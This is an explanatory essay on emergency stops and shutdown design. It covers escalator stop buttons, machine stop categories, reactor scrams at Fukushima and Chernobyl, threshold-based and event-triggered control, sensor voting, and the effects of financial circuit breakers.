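Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. About a dozen people walked past before someone called 911 roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. The legal scholar Oren Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that nobody pressed the stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, after more than 20 minutes. The man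 died ten days later.

Nearly all of that delay came from people rather than the brake, so a brake that worked twice as fast would have saved at most a few seconds. Some passers-by tried to help, and two briefly pulled at him, but they did not use the button.

The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. In July, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. The person ahead hit the stop button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez says about two minutes passed before the escalator stopped. One rescue doesn't show that the campaign worked, especially since someone happened to be standing close by. But reminding riders costs little and addresses the part of the delay that mattered. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons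 as they approach.

Prominent emergency stop buttons on escalators have a drawback, because an abrupt stop can make people fall. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. The signs seem the better choice, since strangulation is much worse than most falls.

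### Immediate and controlled stops

Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought them to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres) so that riders kept their balance. Designers of industrial machines must also choose between stopping at once and stopping gently. The stop categories in the machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 differ in what must keep working during and after the stop.

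| Category | What happens | What has to work during the stop | What has to work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate power cut | Mechanical brakes, or friction alone | Nothing powered |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power cut | Controller, motors and power supply | Nothing powered |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Controller, motors and power supply | The same, for as long as the stop lasts |

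A category 0 stop suits a machine that is safe in any position once its power is cut. It is a poor choice for a heavy roller that would spin for minutes without power when its motor could brake it in seconds. Category 1 suits the roller better, provided the controller still works.

A robot arm in a category 2 stop may look as still as one without power, but feedback control is still running, with a target speed of zero. If the arm is holding up a heavy load, the load stays up only because the motors keep correcting its position. Because the arm still depends on feedback control, it is not in a safe state as defined above, so the standard allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop.

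### Process plants

A chemical plant needs something like a category 1 stop on a much larger scale. A vessel might hold two chemicals that give off heat as they react, with one pump feeding in a chemical, another circulating cooling water, and a motor stirring the mixture. Cutting all the power stops the feed, but it also stops the cooling and stirring while the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and raises the temperature further. It is safer to close the feed valve first and keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has finished.

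In what Perez calls a *sequenced shutdown*, engineers work out the order of steps in advance and build much of it into an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves, which acts when a measured quantity crosses its threshold. Often, loss of power or of a signal moves the process toward its safe state, so the shutdown does not depend on the electricity supply. Relief valves and physical containment serve as backups if the automatic system fails.

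Attackers can target the shutdown software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. If the malware had worked as intended, the plant would have kept running with an unreliable shutdown system.

A badly executed stop is dangerous, so US rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The worker who first notices a leak may not be qualified, and finding someone who is adds delay. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This still involves two people, but neither needs a manager's permission. That is probably about as direct as the procedure can be when a process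 takes skill to stop.

### Aircraft in flight

An unstable aircraft such as the X-29 cannot be shut down safely in the air, so its controller has to keep working until the aircraft is on the ground.

The Airbus A320 is a less extreme case. It is stable, but its pilots move the main control surfaces through computers, with no mechanical connection. According to Stein, if the electronics failed, the plane could continue to cruise, and the crew could bring it down with the help of a weak mechanical trim system. But losing the electronics just before touchdown in an automatic landing could be catastrophic. A designer therefore has to check, for every phase of operation, whether the system would be safe if switched off.

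### Why operators can regulate a reactor

In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. The power is steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Most neutrons come out immediately, and in a typical water-cooled reactor they cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all of them did, a surplus of just 0.1% per generation would make the power grow at a rate of 10 per second, doubling every 0.07 seconds. Proportional feedback would then need a total delay below a tenth of a second.

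Regulation is possible because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are *delayed neutrons*, which come from the decay of fission fragments about 13 seconds after the fission, on average. As long as the surplus is smaller than this delayed fraction, the chain reaction can't keep growing without the delayed neutrons, so their arrival limits how fast it grows. After a small initial jump, the same 0.1% surplus doubles the power in about 40 seconds. A control loop with a 5-second delay then has an aτ of 0.09, which is below even Casella's stricter limit of 0.156.

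But if the surplus exceeds the delayed fraction, the immediate neutrons sustain the growth by themselves, and the growth becomes far too fast for motors and rods to control. Because a reactor's growth rate depends on its state, a shutdown that is fast enough for ordinary disturbances may be far too slow for a large one.

In a scram, neutron-absorbing rods enter the core, within a few seconds in most Western designs, and the chain reaction dies away. The fission fragments keep decaying and giving off heat, which the control rods can't reduce. This *decay heat* is 6 to 7% of full power immediately after the scram, between 1 and 1.5% an hour later, and about half a percent after a day. The operators need to cool the reactor to *cold shutdown*, which TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* defines as having the reactor's water below 100 °C, and to continue some cooling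 after that.

### Fukushima

Three of the six reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant were running when the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck. Sensors detected the ground motion and triggered the scram, which stopped the chain reaction. The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power, and diesel generators started up to replace it. A 2015 report by the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds that up to this point the plant had responded as its designers intended.

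The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls held it back. About ten minutes later, a second wave reached 14 or 15 metres and went over the walls, which were built for 5.5 metres. It flooded the generators or their connections, and in some units the backup batteries too. The plant could no longer cool the three reactors reliably, and the fuel in all of them eventually melted.

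Unit 1's isolation condenser cooled the reactor without a pump. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes inside tanks of cold water, and the condensed water ran back by gravity. After the scram, the condenser was cooling the reactor too fast, so the operators ran a feedback loop by hand, switching it on and off to keep the cooling rate within the prescribed range. They had just switched it off when the tsunami hit.

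The operators could not see the condenser's state until some indicator lamps came back on about two and a half hours later. They then tried to open its valves, but the condenser still did not work. The IAEA infers that other valves, inside the reactor's containment, were closed. Those valves were designed to close if they lost control power, which is the safe response when a pipe has broken and radioactive steam is escaping. Here the pipes were needed for cooling, so a design meant to make a pipe break safer made this accident worse.

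Fire engines began pumping fresh water into Unit 1 about 12.5 hours after the power failure. Half a percent of that reactor's full power is about 7 megawatts, enough to boil away more than nine tonnes of cold water an hour. For the first five and a half hours, the water came from a single truck that carried one tonne and had to keep going back to refill.

One generator, at Unit 6, survived the flood, and workers later connected it to Unit 5. The fuel in those two reactors did not melt. They are an imperfect comparison with the reactors that melted, because they had been out of service before the earthquake and had less decay heat to remove. Still, the scram had succeeded in every reactor that melted, but those reactors lacked cooling. The authorities did not announce a "cold shutdown state" for them until 16 December, nine months after the scram.

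### Chernobyl

Shutting down the reactor probably made the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 worse. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite sustains the chain reaction by slowing neutrons, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and makes more steam. At normal power, other effects outweighed this one. On the night of the accident, the operators were running Unit 4 at about a sixteenth of its normal power for a test, and at that level the other effects no longer outweighed it. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), boiling away all the water in an RBMK with a typical fuel load would have produced a surplus four to five times the delayed fraction.

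The control rods had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods and kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. In a scram, the graphite moved down and pushed that water out before the absorber could reach the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up, an effect engineers call a *positive scram*.

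The size of the effect depended on the state of the reactor, which was close to the worst possible that night. The operators had raised almost all the control rods to keep the reactor running. The upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors, so the reaction in the lower half could run away on its own.

The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in because they had to push through water in narrow channels. From the final rise in power, Stein estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2.0 per second, which means a doubling time of less than half a second. At that rate, the power would double 39 times or more in 18 seconds, and even a shutdown with a 1,000-to-1 range of detection would need a total delay of less than 3.5 to 4.6 seconds. These rods did not start with their tips in the active part of the core. If they had, they would have begun to help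 as soon as they moved, and the full 18 seconds would somewhat overstate the delay.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operator at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Alarms for a rapid power rise came on three seconds later, and the operating log then records severe shocks and control rods that stopped before reaching the bottom. What started the runaway is still uncertain. The slowing of the coolant pumps may have caused enough boiling to start it, or the rods may have started it. The IAEA calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and adds that it hardly matters which came last, since a flaw that could have destroyed the reactor should not have existed.

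The automatic trip that the operators had blocked might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because it would have inserted the same rods. The agency wrote in 1986 that this trip would have saved the reactor, but withdrew the claim in 1992. Before the power began its final rise, the reactor had already left the range of conditions from which a scram could bring it to a safe state. A threshold on power alone could not have detected this.

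A warning could only have come from the position of the rods. The plant calculated a related quantity, the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the rod absorption in the core as an equivalent number of rods. But the equipment for it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and the margin did not trigger any automatic protection. The operators thought of it mainly as a guide to keeping the power evenly distributed. Every rod they raised to keep the reactor running also reduced their ability to stop it, a conflict that arises when the same hardware is used for both control and shutdown.

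Engineers had discovered the positive scram in 1983 at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and said design changes would follow, but made none. The plants did not adopt the recommended operating limits either, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

After the accident, according to the IAEA, Soviet engineers added fixed absorbers to the remaining RBMKs and used more highly enriched fuel, which weakened the effect of boiling on the reaction. They made the scram faster, displayed the operating reactivity margin in the control room, and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

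## When occasional action beats constant adjustment

Operators rarely scram a reactor, partly because each scram is expensive. Many smaller interventions, such as sending a technician to reset a machine, also have a fixed cost, however small the correction. In these cases, correcting every small deviation wastes money, so it is better to wait until the deviation reaches a certain size. These occasional corrections are still a form of regulation because normal operation continues afterwards.

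### How the cost of acting shapes the policy

Cai, Rosenbaum and Tankov (2015), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Optimal Tracking*, study someone who follows a randomly moving target, such as a fund manager whose portfolio should match a stock index. If the penalty for a deviation rises with its square, the best policy depends on what the manager pays for corrections:

- If the cost rises with the square of the speed of correction, slow corrections cost almost nothing. The manager should use proportional feedback all the time.
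- If the cost is proportional to the amount corrected, like a percentage commission, the manager should do nothing inside a band around the target. At the edge, the manager should correct just enough to stay inside.
- If each correction has a fixed cost, the manager should wait for the edge of a band and then make one large correction. Mathematicians call this *impulse control*.

### A worked example with a fixed cost

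Suppose a cutting machine drifts from its correct setting at random, with no tendency in either direction. Let x be its error, and let σ² be the variance that the drift adds per day. The error costs qx² per day in scrapped parts. A gauge measures x all the time, but only a technician can reset x to zero, and each visit costs K. The factory calls the technician when x reaches d or −d, and it needs to choose the d that minimizes the combined cost of scrap and visits.

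Without a visit, the average of x² after t days would be σ²t. A visit happens when x² reaches d², so the average time between visits is d²/σ² days and the visits cost Kσ²/d² per day.

The error starts at zero after each visit, and the next visit comes as soon as it reaches an edge, so it spends most of its time near the middle. Its probability distribution is a triangle with its peak at zero and its ends at ±d. The average of x² over that triangle is d²/6. The total cost per day is therefore

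qd²/6 + Kσ²/d²

A wider band means more scrap but fewer visits. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives qd/3 = 2Kσ²/d³, and so

d = (6Kσ²/q)^(1/4)

With the error in hundredths of a millimetre, a σ² of 1 and a q of £4, the results are:

| Cost of a visit | Best d | Average time between visits | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| £54 | 3 | 9 days | £12 |
| £0.54 | 0.95 | 22 hours | £1.20 |
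| £0.0054 | 0.3 | 2.2 hours | £0.12 |

As K falls to zero, the band shrinks to nothing and the policy becomes constant adjustment. The band shrinks slowly because its width varies with the fourth root of K, so a visit that costs 10,000 times less narrows it only tenfold. Even a small cost can therefore justify a lot of inaction. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, reached a similar conclusion about firms that pay a small cost to change prices or undo an investment.

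Because of the fourth root, errors in estimating K also have little effect on the total cost. A manager who overestimates K by a factor of two sets the band 19% too wide, which raises the total cost by 6%.

The band can disappear only if acting has no cost besides the fixed one. If the technician instead charges h per unit of correction, the band's edges are at (3hσ²/4q)^(1/3), according to the formula from Cai and colleagues, however small the corrections are.

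When adjustments have both a fixed and a per-unit cost, it is usually best to stop short of the target. The last unit of correction costs as much as the first but achieves less, because the penalty for being off target is nearly flat close to the target. Dai and Yao (2011), in *Optimal Control of Brownian Inventory Models with Convex Holding Cost*, prove that the best policy for a warehouse with randomly changing stock has four levels. When stock falls to the lowest level, the firm raises it to the second, and when stock reaches the highest level, the firm reduces it to the third. As the fixed costs fall to zero, the two lower levels merge, as do the two upper ones, and the firm makes tiny adjustments to keep stock between the two remaining levels. The proof covers a wide range of storage costs but assumes that adjustments take effect immediately.

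### Acting on a threshold or on a schedule

The factory could also send the technician at fixed intervals, which is easier to plan. Acting when the state crosses a threshold is called *event-triggered control*. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two approaches for this kind of random drift.

If the technician comes every h days, the variance of the error grows from zero to σ²h between visits and averages σ²h/2. A threshold d that produces the same number of visits satisfies d² = σ²h, so its average variance is σ²h/6, a third as much. The schedule does worse because the technician sometimes visits a machine that is almost right, while one that has drifted badly stays uncorrected until its next scheduled visit.

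A conventional digital controller does worse still, with 4.7 times the variance of the threshold policy. It applies a steady correction until its next reading, whereas the technician can move the state straight to zero. Most of the threshold policy's improvement over this controller comes from the timing of the corrections.

The financial saving is smaller than the reduction in variance. In the £54 example, the best fixed schedule, a visit every 5.2 days, costs about £20.80 per day in total. The threshold policy costs £12 per day, which is 42% less.

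*On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that, for a single drifting quantity, no event-triggered controller that acts equally often on average achieves a lower variance than a simple threshold rule. The result also covers noisy measurements and limits on control effort.

Åström and Bernhardsson found that the threshold's advantage over a conventional controller is larger for an unstable system, especially when corrections are rare. In such a system, a deviation grows exponentially until the next scheduled correction.

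### Where the advantage shrinks

The threshold policy needs frequent measurements, even though it acts rarely. If the controller makes only about ten checks in the time the state typically takes to reach the edge, the variance for a given band is about 45% higher than with continuous measurement, by Åström and Bernhardsson's formula. This is because the state can go well past the edge between checks.

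When corrections can be made very often, their exact timing matters little. Thelander Andrén (2020), in *On LQG-Optimal Event-Based Sampling*, explains that periodic and event-triggered control then both perform almost as well as continuous control. Thelander Andrén also lists the unpredictable timing of corrections as a practical drawback of event-triggered control. That makes it harder to share a computer, or a technician, between several machines.

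The advantage also shrinks when one correction must handle many quantities. *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling* (Meister and Allgöwer, 2023) considers n quantities that drift independently and a controller that resets them all together. If the controller acts when their combined distance from the target reaches a limit, the variance is n/(n + 2) of what a schedule would give. That is 33% for one quantity, 50% for two, 83% for ten and 98% for a hundred. If the controller instead acts whenever any single quantity crosses its own threshold, a schedule is better once there are enough quantities.

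The same problem affects groups of machines that each watch only themselves. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) models agents that try to stay together while drifting at random. When one agent drifts past a threshold, the whole group resets to a common point. The paper proves that resetting on a regular schedule works better once the group exceeds a certain size, which its simulations put between 30 and 55 agents. Changing the threshold does not help. In a large group, some agent soon crosses its threshold while most of the others are still well inside theirs. The crossings then act like an irregular timer, which is worse than a regular one because large deviations build up in the long gaps.

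Meister and colleagues suspect that the cause is the agents' lack of information about the whole group. Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Distributed Event-Triggered Consensus Control of Discrete-Time Linear Multi-Agent Systems*, work around this by setting in advance a limit on how far the group's performance may fall below that of constant communication, and giving each agent a share of it. Each agent can then decide when to communicate using only local information, and the group still stays within the limit.

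Event-triggered control can save small groups of agents a lot of communication and computation. In a robot testbed experiment from *Distributed Event-Triggered Distance-Based Formation Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), six agents needed about 80% fewer updates with event-triggered control than with a controller that acted every 0.033 seconds. They also kept the formation slightly better.

Delay also reduces the advantage of event-triggered control. A message sent only when the state crosses a threshold carries information in its timing, and the absence of a message shows that the threshold has not been crossed. In *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels*, Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2017) show that with no delay, the timing can supply nearly all the information that the data-rate theorem requires, so the messages can contain very little.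 But the timing becomes useless once the delay reaches one doubling time. Beyond that, the sensor has to send more than the theorem's minimum of one bit per doubling time, because its messages are out of date when they arrive.

Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022) found in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* that delays and lost messages on a busy shared network can make event-triggered control perform worse than sending the same average number of messages on a schedule.

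The comparisons of variance above assume random disturbances. For the worst possible disturbance, *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control* (2023) shows that event-triggered control can't give a better guarantee than the best periodic controller while sending fewer messages on average. In one of its examples, a deliberately designed disturbance makes the event-triggered controller transmit at every opportunity. An engineer who expects deliberate attacks should therefore not count on the savings seen under random disturbances.

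### The fastest way back to the target

The technician could reset the machine instantly, but most controllers have limited force and need time to change the system's state. Suppose a cart is standing 100 metres from its target and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s². The fastest way to reach the target and stop there is to accelerate at full force for the first 50 metres and brake at full force for the last 50. This takes 20 seconds, compared with about 28 at half the force.

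No plan gets the cart to the target sooner than accelerating fully and then braking fully. At each point on the track, the cart can go no faster than full acceleration from the start would allow, and no faster than full braking could stop by the target. The first limit rises along the track and the second falls, and they meet halfway. Accelerating fully to that point and then braking fully keeps the cart at the lower of the two limits all the way.

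In *bang-bang control*, the controller switches between two extremes. It suits hardware that can only be on or off, such as the thrusters on some satellites. If the controller is moving a cart to a target and stopping it there, it has to reverse the force along the way, because the cart builds up speed that it must then lose. If a system has no momentum, the controller can push at full force until the system reaches its target and then stop.

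The timing of the switch matters. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the controller was designed for, the cart overshoots by 5.6 metres. If it starts braking half a second late, it overshoots by about 10 metres. A designer can reduce this risk by using full force only for large deviations and proportional feedback near the target.

### Hysteresis

Near the target, a bang-bang controller can switch back and forth rapidly, because each small overshoot triggers full force in the other direction. Engineers call this *chattering*, and it wears out valves and relays. A noisy sensor causes the same problem in any controller with a single threshold, since a state close to the threshold appears to cross it repeatedly.

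Hysteresis prevents this by separating the thresholds for switching on and off. Suppose a room warms by 0.2 °C per minute with the heater on and cools by 0.1 °C per minute with it off. With thresholds at 19 and 21 °C, warming takes 10 minutes and cooling takes 20, so the heater comes on 48 times a day. If the thresholds are only 0.1 °C apart, it comes on 960 times a day. The gap also has to be wider than the sensor's jitter, or noise alone will trigger the heater. However, a wider gap makes the temperature swing more.

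Firms behave similarly when entering and leaving a market. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait until the price is well above their long-run average cost before investing, then put up with losses for a long time before leaving. A temporary rise in prices can therefore draw in a firm that stays after prices fall back. Economists call this lasting effect of a temporary change "hysteresis". It arises because reversing a decision is costly and the future is uncertain, so waiting can be worthwhile.

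Another way to limit switching is to guarantee a minimum time between interventions. *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025) derives such guarantees from measurements of a system, without a complete model of it. In one example, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.00007 of the model's time units. That rules out infinitely fast switching, but a machine with moving parts would need a much longer gap.

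### False alarms

A shutdown costs much more than a technician's visit, so false alarms are expensive. Suppose a detector checks a system every second and wrongly reports danger once in every 1,000 checks. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, it would shut the system down about 86 times if its errors were independent and the system restarted at once. If each restart took an hour, the system would run for less than a quarter of the time, and someone would probably disconnect the detector.

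A higher trip threshold reduces false alarms. If the sensor's noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the normal reading produces one false alarm per 1,000 readings. Raising it to 5.4 standard deviations would cut false alarms to about one a year. But a real deviation that doubles every 10 minutes would take 8 minutes longer to reach the higher threshold.

The system may not have 8 minutes to spare, because the threshold also has to be low enough for the shutdown to take effect in time. Suppose the largest deviation from which a shutdown can still prevent harm is 50 standard deviations of the noise. The highest safe threshold, Le^(−aτ), then gives:

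| Total delay | Highest safe threshold | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.25 standard deviations | One in about 150 years |
| 35 minutes | 4.4 | One every 2.3 days |
| 40 minutes | 3.1 | 77 a day |

Ten minutes of extra delay makes a negligible problem unworkable. The 150-year figure is too optimistic for real equipment, since sensors break and wires come loose much more often than that. The steep rise in false trips is more realistic, because a lower threshold falls within the range of ordinary noise.

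Waiting for confirmation can reduce false trips. If the detector has to report danger three times in a row before a shutdown, independent errors would cause a false trip only once in about 32 years, and the response would be just two seconds slower. This works for brief glitches but not for a sensor stuck at a high reading, which will repeat the same error every second.

### Sensor voting

Using several sensors protects against a single stuck one. The designer then has to decide how many of them must agree before the system shuts down. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and has a 1% chance of being broken and silent when real danger arises. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

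| Rule for shutting down | False trips | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports danger | 86 a day | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of three | 259 a day | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three | One every 3.9 days | 1 in 3,400 |
| All three | One in 32 years | 1 in 34 |

Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false trips, but a single broken sensor can then prevent a shutdown. Acting on any one sensor makes missed shutdowns less likely but causes more false trips. A majority vote reduces both errors compared with a single sensor, because two sensors have to fail in the same way before the system makes a mistake. One false trip every four days may still be too many, and the designer could reduce the rate further by requiring two or three votes in a row to trigger a shutdown.

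These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a voltage spike. That adds nearly one false trip a day, whether the rule requires two sensors to agree or all three. If all three must agree, false trips would go from one in 32 years to almost one a day. Adding more sensors of the same type would not help, but it might help to replace one with a sensor that measures something else or has its own power supply.

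## How anticipation changes the effect of a stop: evidence from financial markets

An approaching scram does not make a reactor's power rise faster, so the formula for the highest safe trip threshold, Le^(−aτ), can use the same growth rate *a* wherever the designer puts the threshold. In a financial market, the growth rate can depend on the threshold. If traders know that the exchange will stop trading once prices have fallen 7%, some may sell after a 6% fall to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their sales push the price toward the 7% threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

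A *circuit breaker* is a trading halt triggered by a price move. US exchanges introduced a market-wide one in 1988, after the market fell more than 20% in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halt is supposed to give people time to find out what is happening, so that they trade on information instead of panic.

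### Why traders might sell early

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the magnet effect in a 1994 model. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a later review for the UK government, he explains that investors who fear losing the chance to trade will bring their trades forward as the price nears the limit, which makes the price more volatile.

Suppose a fund has to raise cash today by selling a large block of shares. Selling gradually over the afternoon would cost it £0.3 million in lower prices, while selling everything at once would cost £1 million. If trading stops before the fund has sold, it has to find the cash elsewhere at a cost of £5 million. Selling at once is cheaper when the chance of a halt exceeds about 15%. The fund's sale lowers the price, which raises the chance of a halt for every other fund, including those that had been willing to wait.

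Each fund in this example makes a sensible decision without panicking, but together they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Subrahmanyam adds that traders may also move to a related market that is still open, which shifts the volatility there.

### A model without panic

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) calculates how large the effect could be. Its model has one share, which pays a dividend at the end of the day, and two groups of investors. The optimists own 90% of the wealth and forecast the dividend correctly. The pessimists own 10% and underestimate the dividend's expected growth by two percentage points a day.

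Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth, so it stays close to the optimists' valuation. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is risky, but they can sell some of the shares if bad news arrives.

If a rule closes the market for the rest of the day when the price falls 5%, investors who enter the closure with borrowed money can't sell if the news gets worse, and could lose everything. The optimists therefore sell shares to the pessimists to repay all their loans by the time the market closes. The pessimists have to be willing to put all their wealth into the share, so the price at closure must fall to their valuation, even though they own only a tenth of the wealth.

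Investors can foresee this, so the price starts to fall below its normal level before it reaches the threshold. Each piece of bad news now has two effects. It lowers the expected dividend, and it also brings closer the moment when the pessimists set the price. Chen and colleagues calculate the result for different times of day:

| Time | Largest reduction in price | Volatility at the threshold | Volatility without a breaker |
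|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through the day | 1.2% | 6% a day | About 3% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.3% | 4.5% a day | About 3% |

At a volatility of 6%, a given piece of news moves the price about twice as far as it moves the expected dividend. The price is therefore more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a circuit breaker. A regulator who relies on prices from a period without a circuit breaker will underestimate how often a new one would trip.

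The breaker partly works as intended, making daily price moves of more than 6.5% rarer, but it makes moves of 4.5% to 6.5% more common. Surprisingly, it amplifies volatility most when the pessimists have the least wealth, because the price then has the furthest to fall from the optimists' valuation to the pessimists'.

The main example makes the extreme assumption that the dividend can fall by any amount while the market is closed, so even a small loan could ruin the borrower. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the dividend could lose at most about half its value in a day. The price was still lower and more volatile when the optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth. But when they owned 90%, as in the main example, both effects reversed. The mechanism is plausible, but the direction of its effect depends on who owns the shares and how much they can safely borrow.

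The model also leaves out the confusion that a halt is meant to reduce, so it measures the harms of a halt better than the benefits. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) use a different approach to model the same feedback, in which the expectation of a halt affects the price, and also find higher volatility before a halt is triggered.

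### When a halt can prevent a run

Anticipation can also have the opposite effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012) considers traders who might urgently need cash later. The market can absorb only a limited number of shares at once, so a trader who expects everyone else to sell now will want to sell first. The result resembles a bank run, with most traders selling only because they fear that others will.

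A circuit breaker can prevent this by blocking the early rush, so that people trade only once they know whether they need cash. But in the model this works only if the threshold is in an intermediate range and traders expect to lose a lot if they have to sell later. A very loose threshold does nothing, and a very tight one blocks people who need cash. If the threshold is tight and the expected loss is small, early selling stays just below the level that triggers a halt, but the later emergency sales trigger one. Traders foresee that they may not be able to sell when they need to, so more of them sell early, which is again the magnet effect.

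Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, give another reason for a halt. In a fast-moving market, potential buyers don't know what price they will pay when their order goes through, so they stay away just when sellers need them. A well-designed pause can bring them back by letting them learn how many shares are for sale. This benefit comes from better information and is separate from any calming effect.

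### How to tell whether a halt helped

Prices that recover after a halt might have recovered anyway. To measure a halt's effect, a researcher needs to compare it with similar price falls without a halt. These are hard to find for market-wide breakers, which stopped US trading on only one day between 1988 and the start of 2020, 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour that day after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. The index reached the next threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market for the day. The market steadied the next morning.

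Halts in single shares are more common. A 1994 study by Lee, Ready and Seguin, which Subrahmanyam describes, matched halts on the New York Stock Exchange with "pseudo-halts", similar price moves in the same share without a halt. Trading volume was higher for three days after the real halts than after the pseudo-halts, and volatility for one day. This is evidence against a calming effect, but it isn't decisive, because exchange officials chose when to stop trading, often in response to important news, and may have picked the cases that were going to be turbulent.

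A laboratory experiment avoids that problem because the researcher decides which markets have a breaker. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran one in 2001 and found that people traded faster as the price approached the trigger, as the magnet effect predicts. But the participants traded in a simple experimental market, and professional traders who can use other markets might behave differently.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

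At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investment firm started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini futures, or 75,000 contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. According to the official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 of the contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning.

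At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes, according to testimony by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. In a statement on the official report, CME Group (2010) says the pause let buyers enter orders, which set off the recovery.

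CME Group has an interest in saying that its own safeguard worked, but the timing supports that claim. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program, and the fall ended within seconds of it. Still, the low price may already have been attracting buyers. A better test would compare this pause with moments when the futures market was equally thin and falling equally fast but Stop Logic narrowly failed to trigger.

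The magnet effect was probably weak here. The trigger depended on the orders waiting in the market, so it was harder to predict than a 7% fall in an index, and a trader caught by the pause could sell again five seconds later.

The share market had no such pause. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), the Dow fell as much as 9.2%, just short of the 10% that was then the first threshold for a market-wide halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules Subrahmanyam describes required no halt for a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. Some shares sold for a penny because the only buy orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. IEX reports a consensus that a market-wide halt would have helped that day, and regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%.

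### Single-share halts on 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, US regulators also introduced price bands for individual shares, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes the band as a percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Shares can't trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

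On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in China, US shares opened sharply lower. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and funds, nearly three each on average. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

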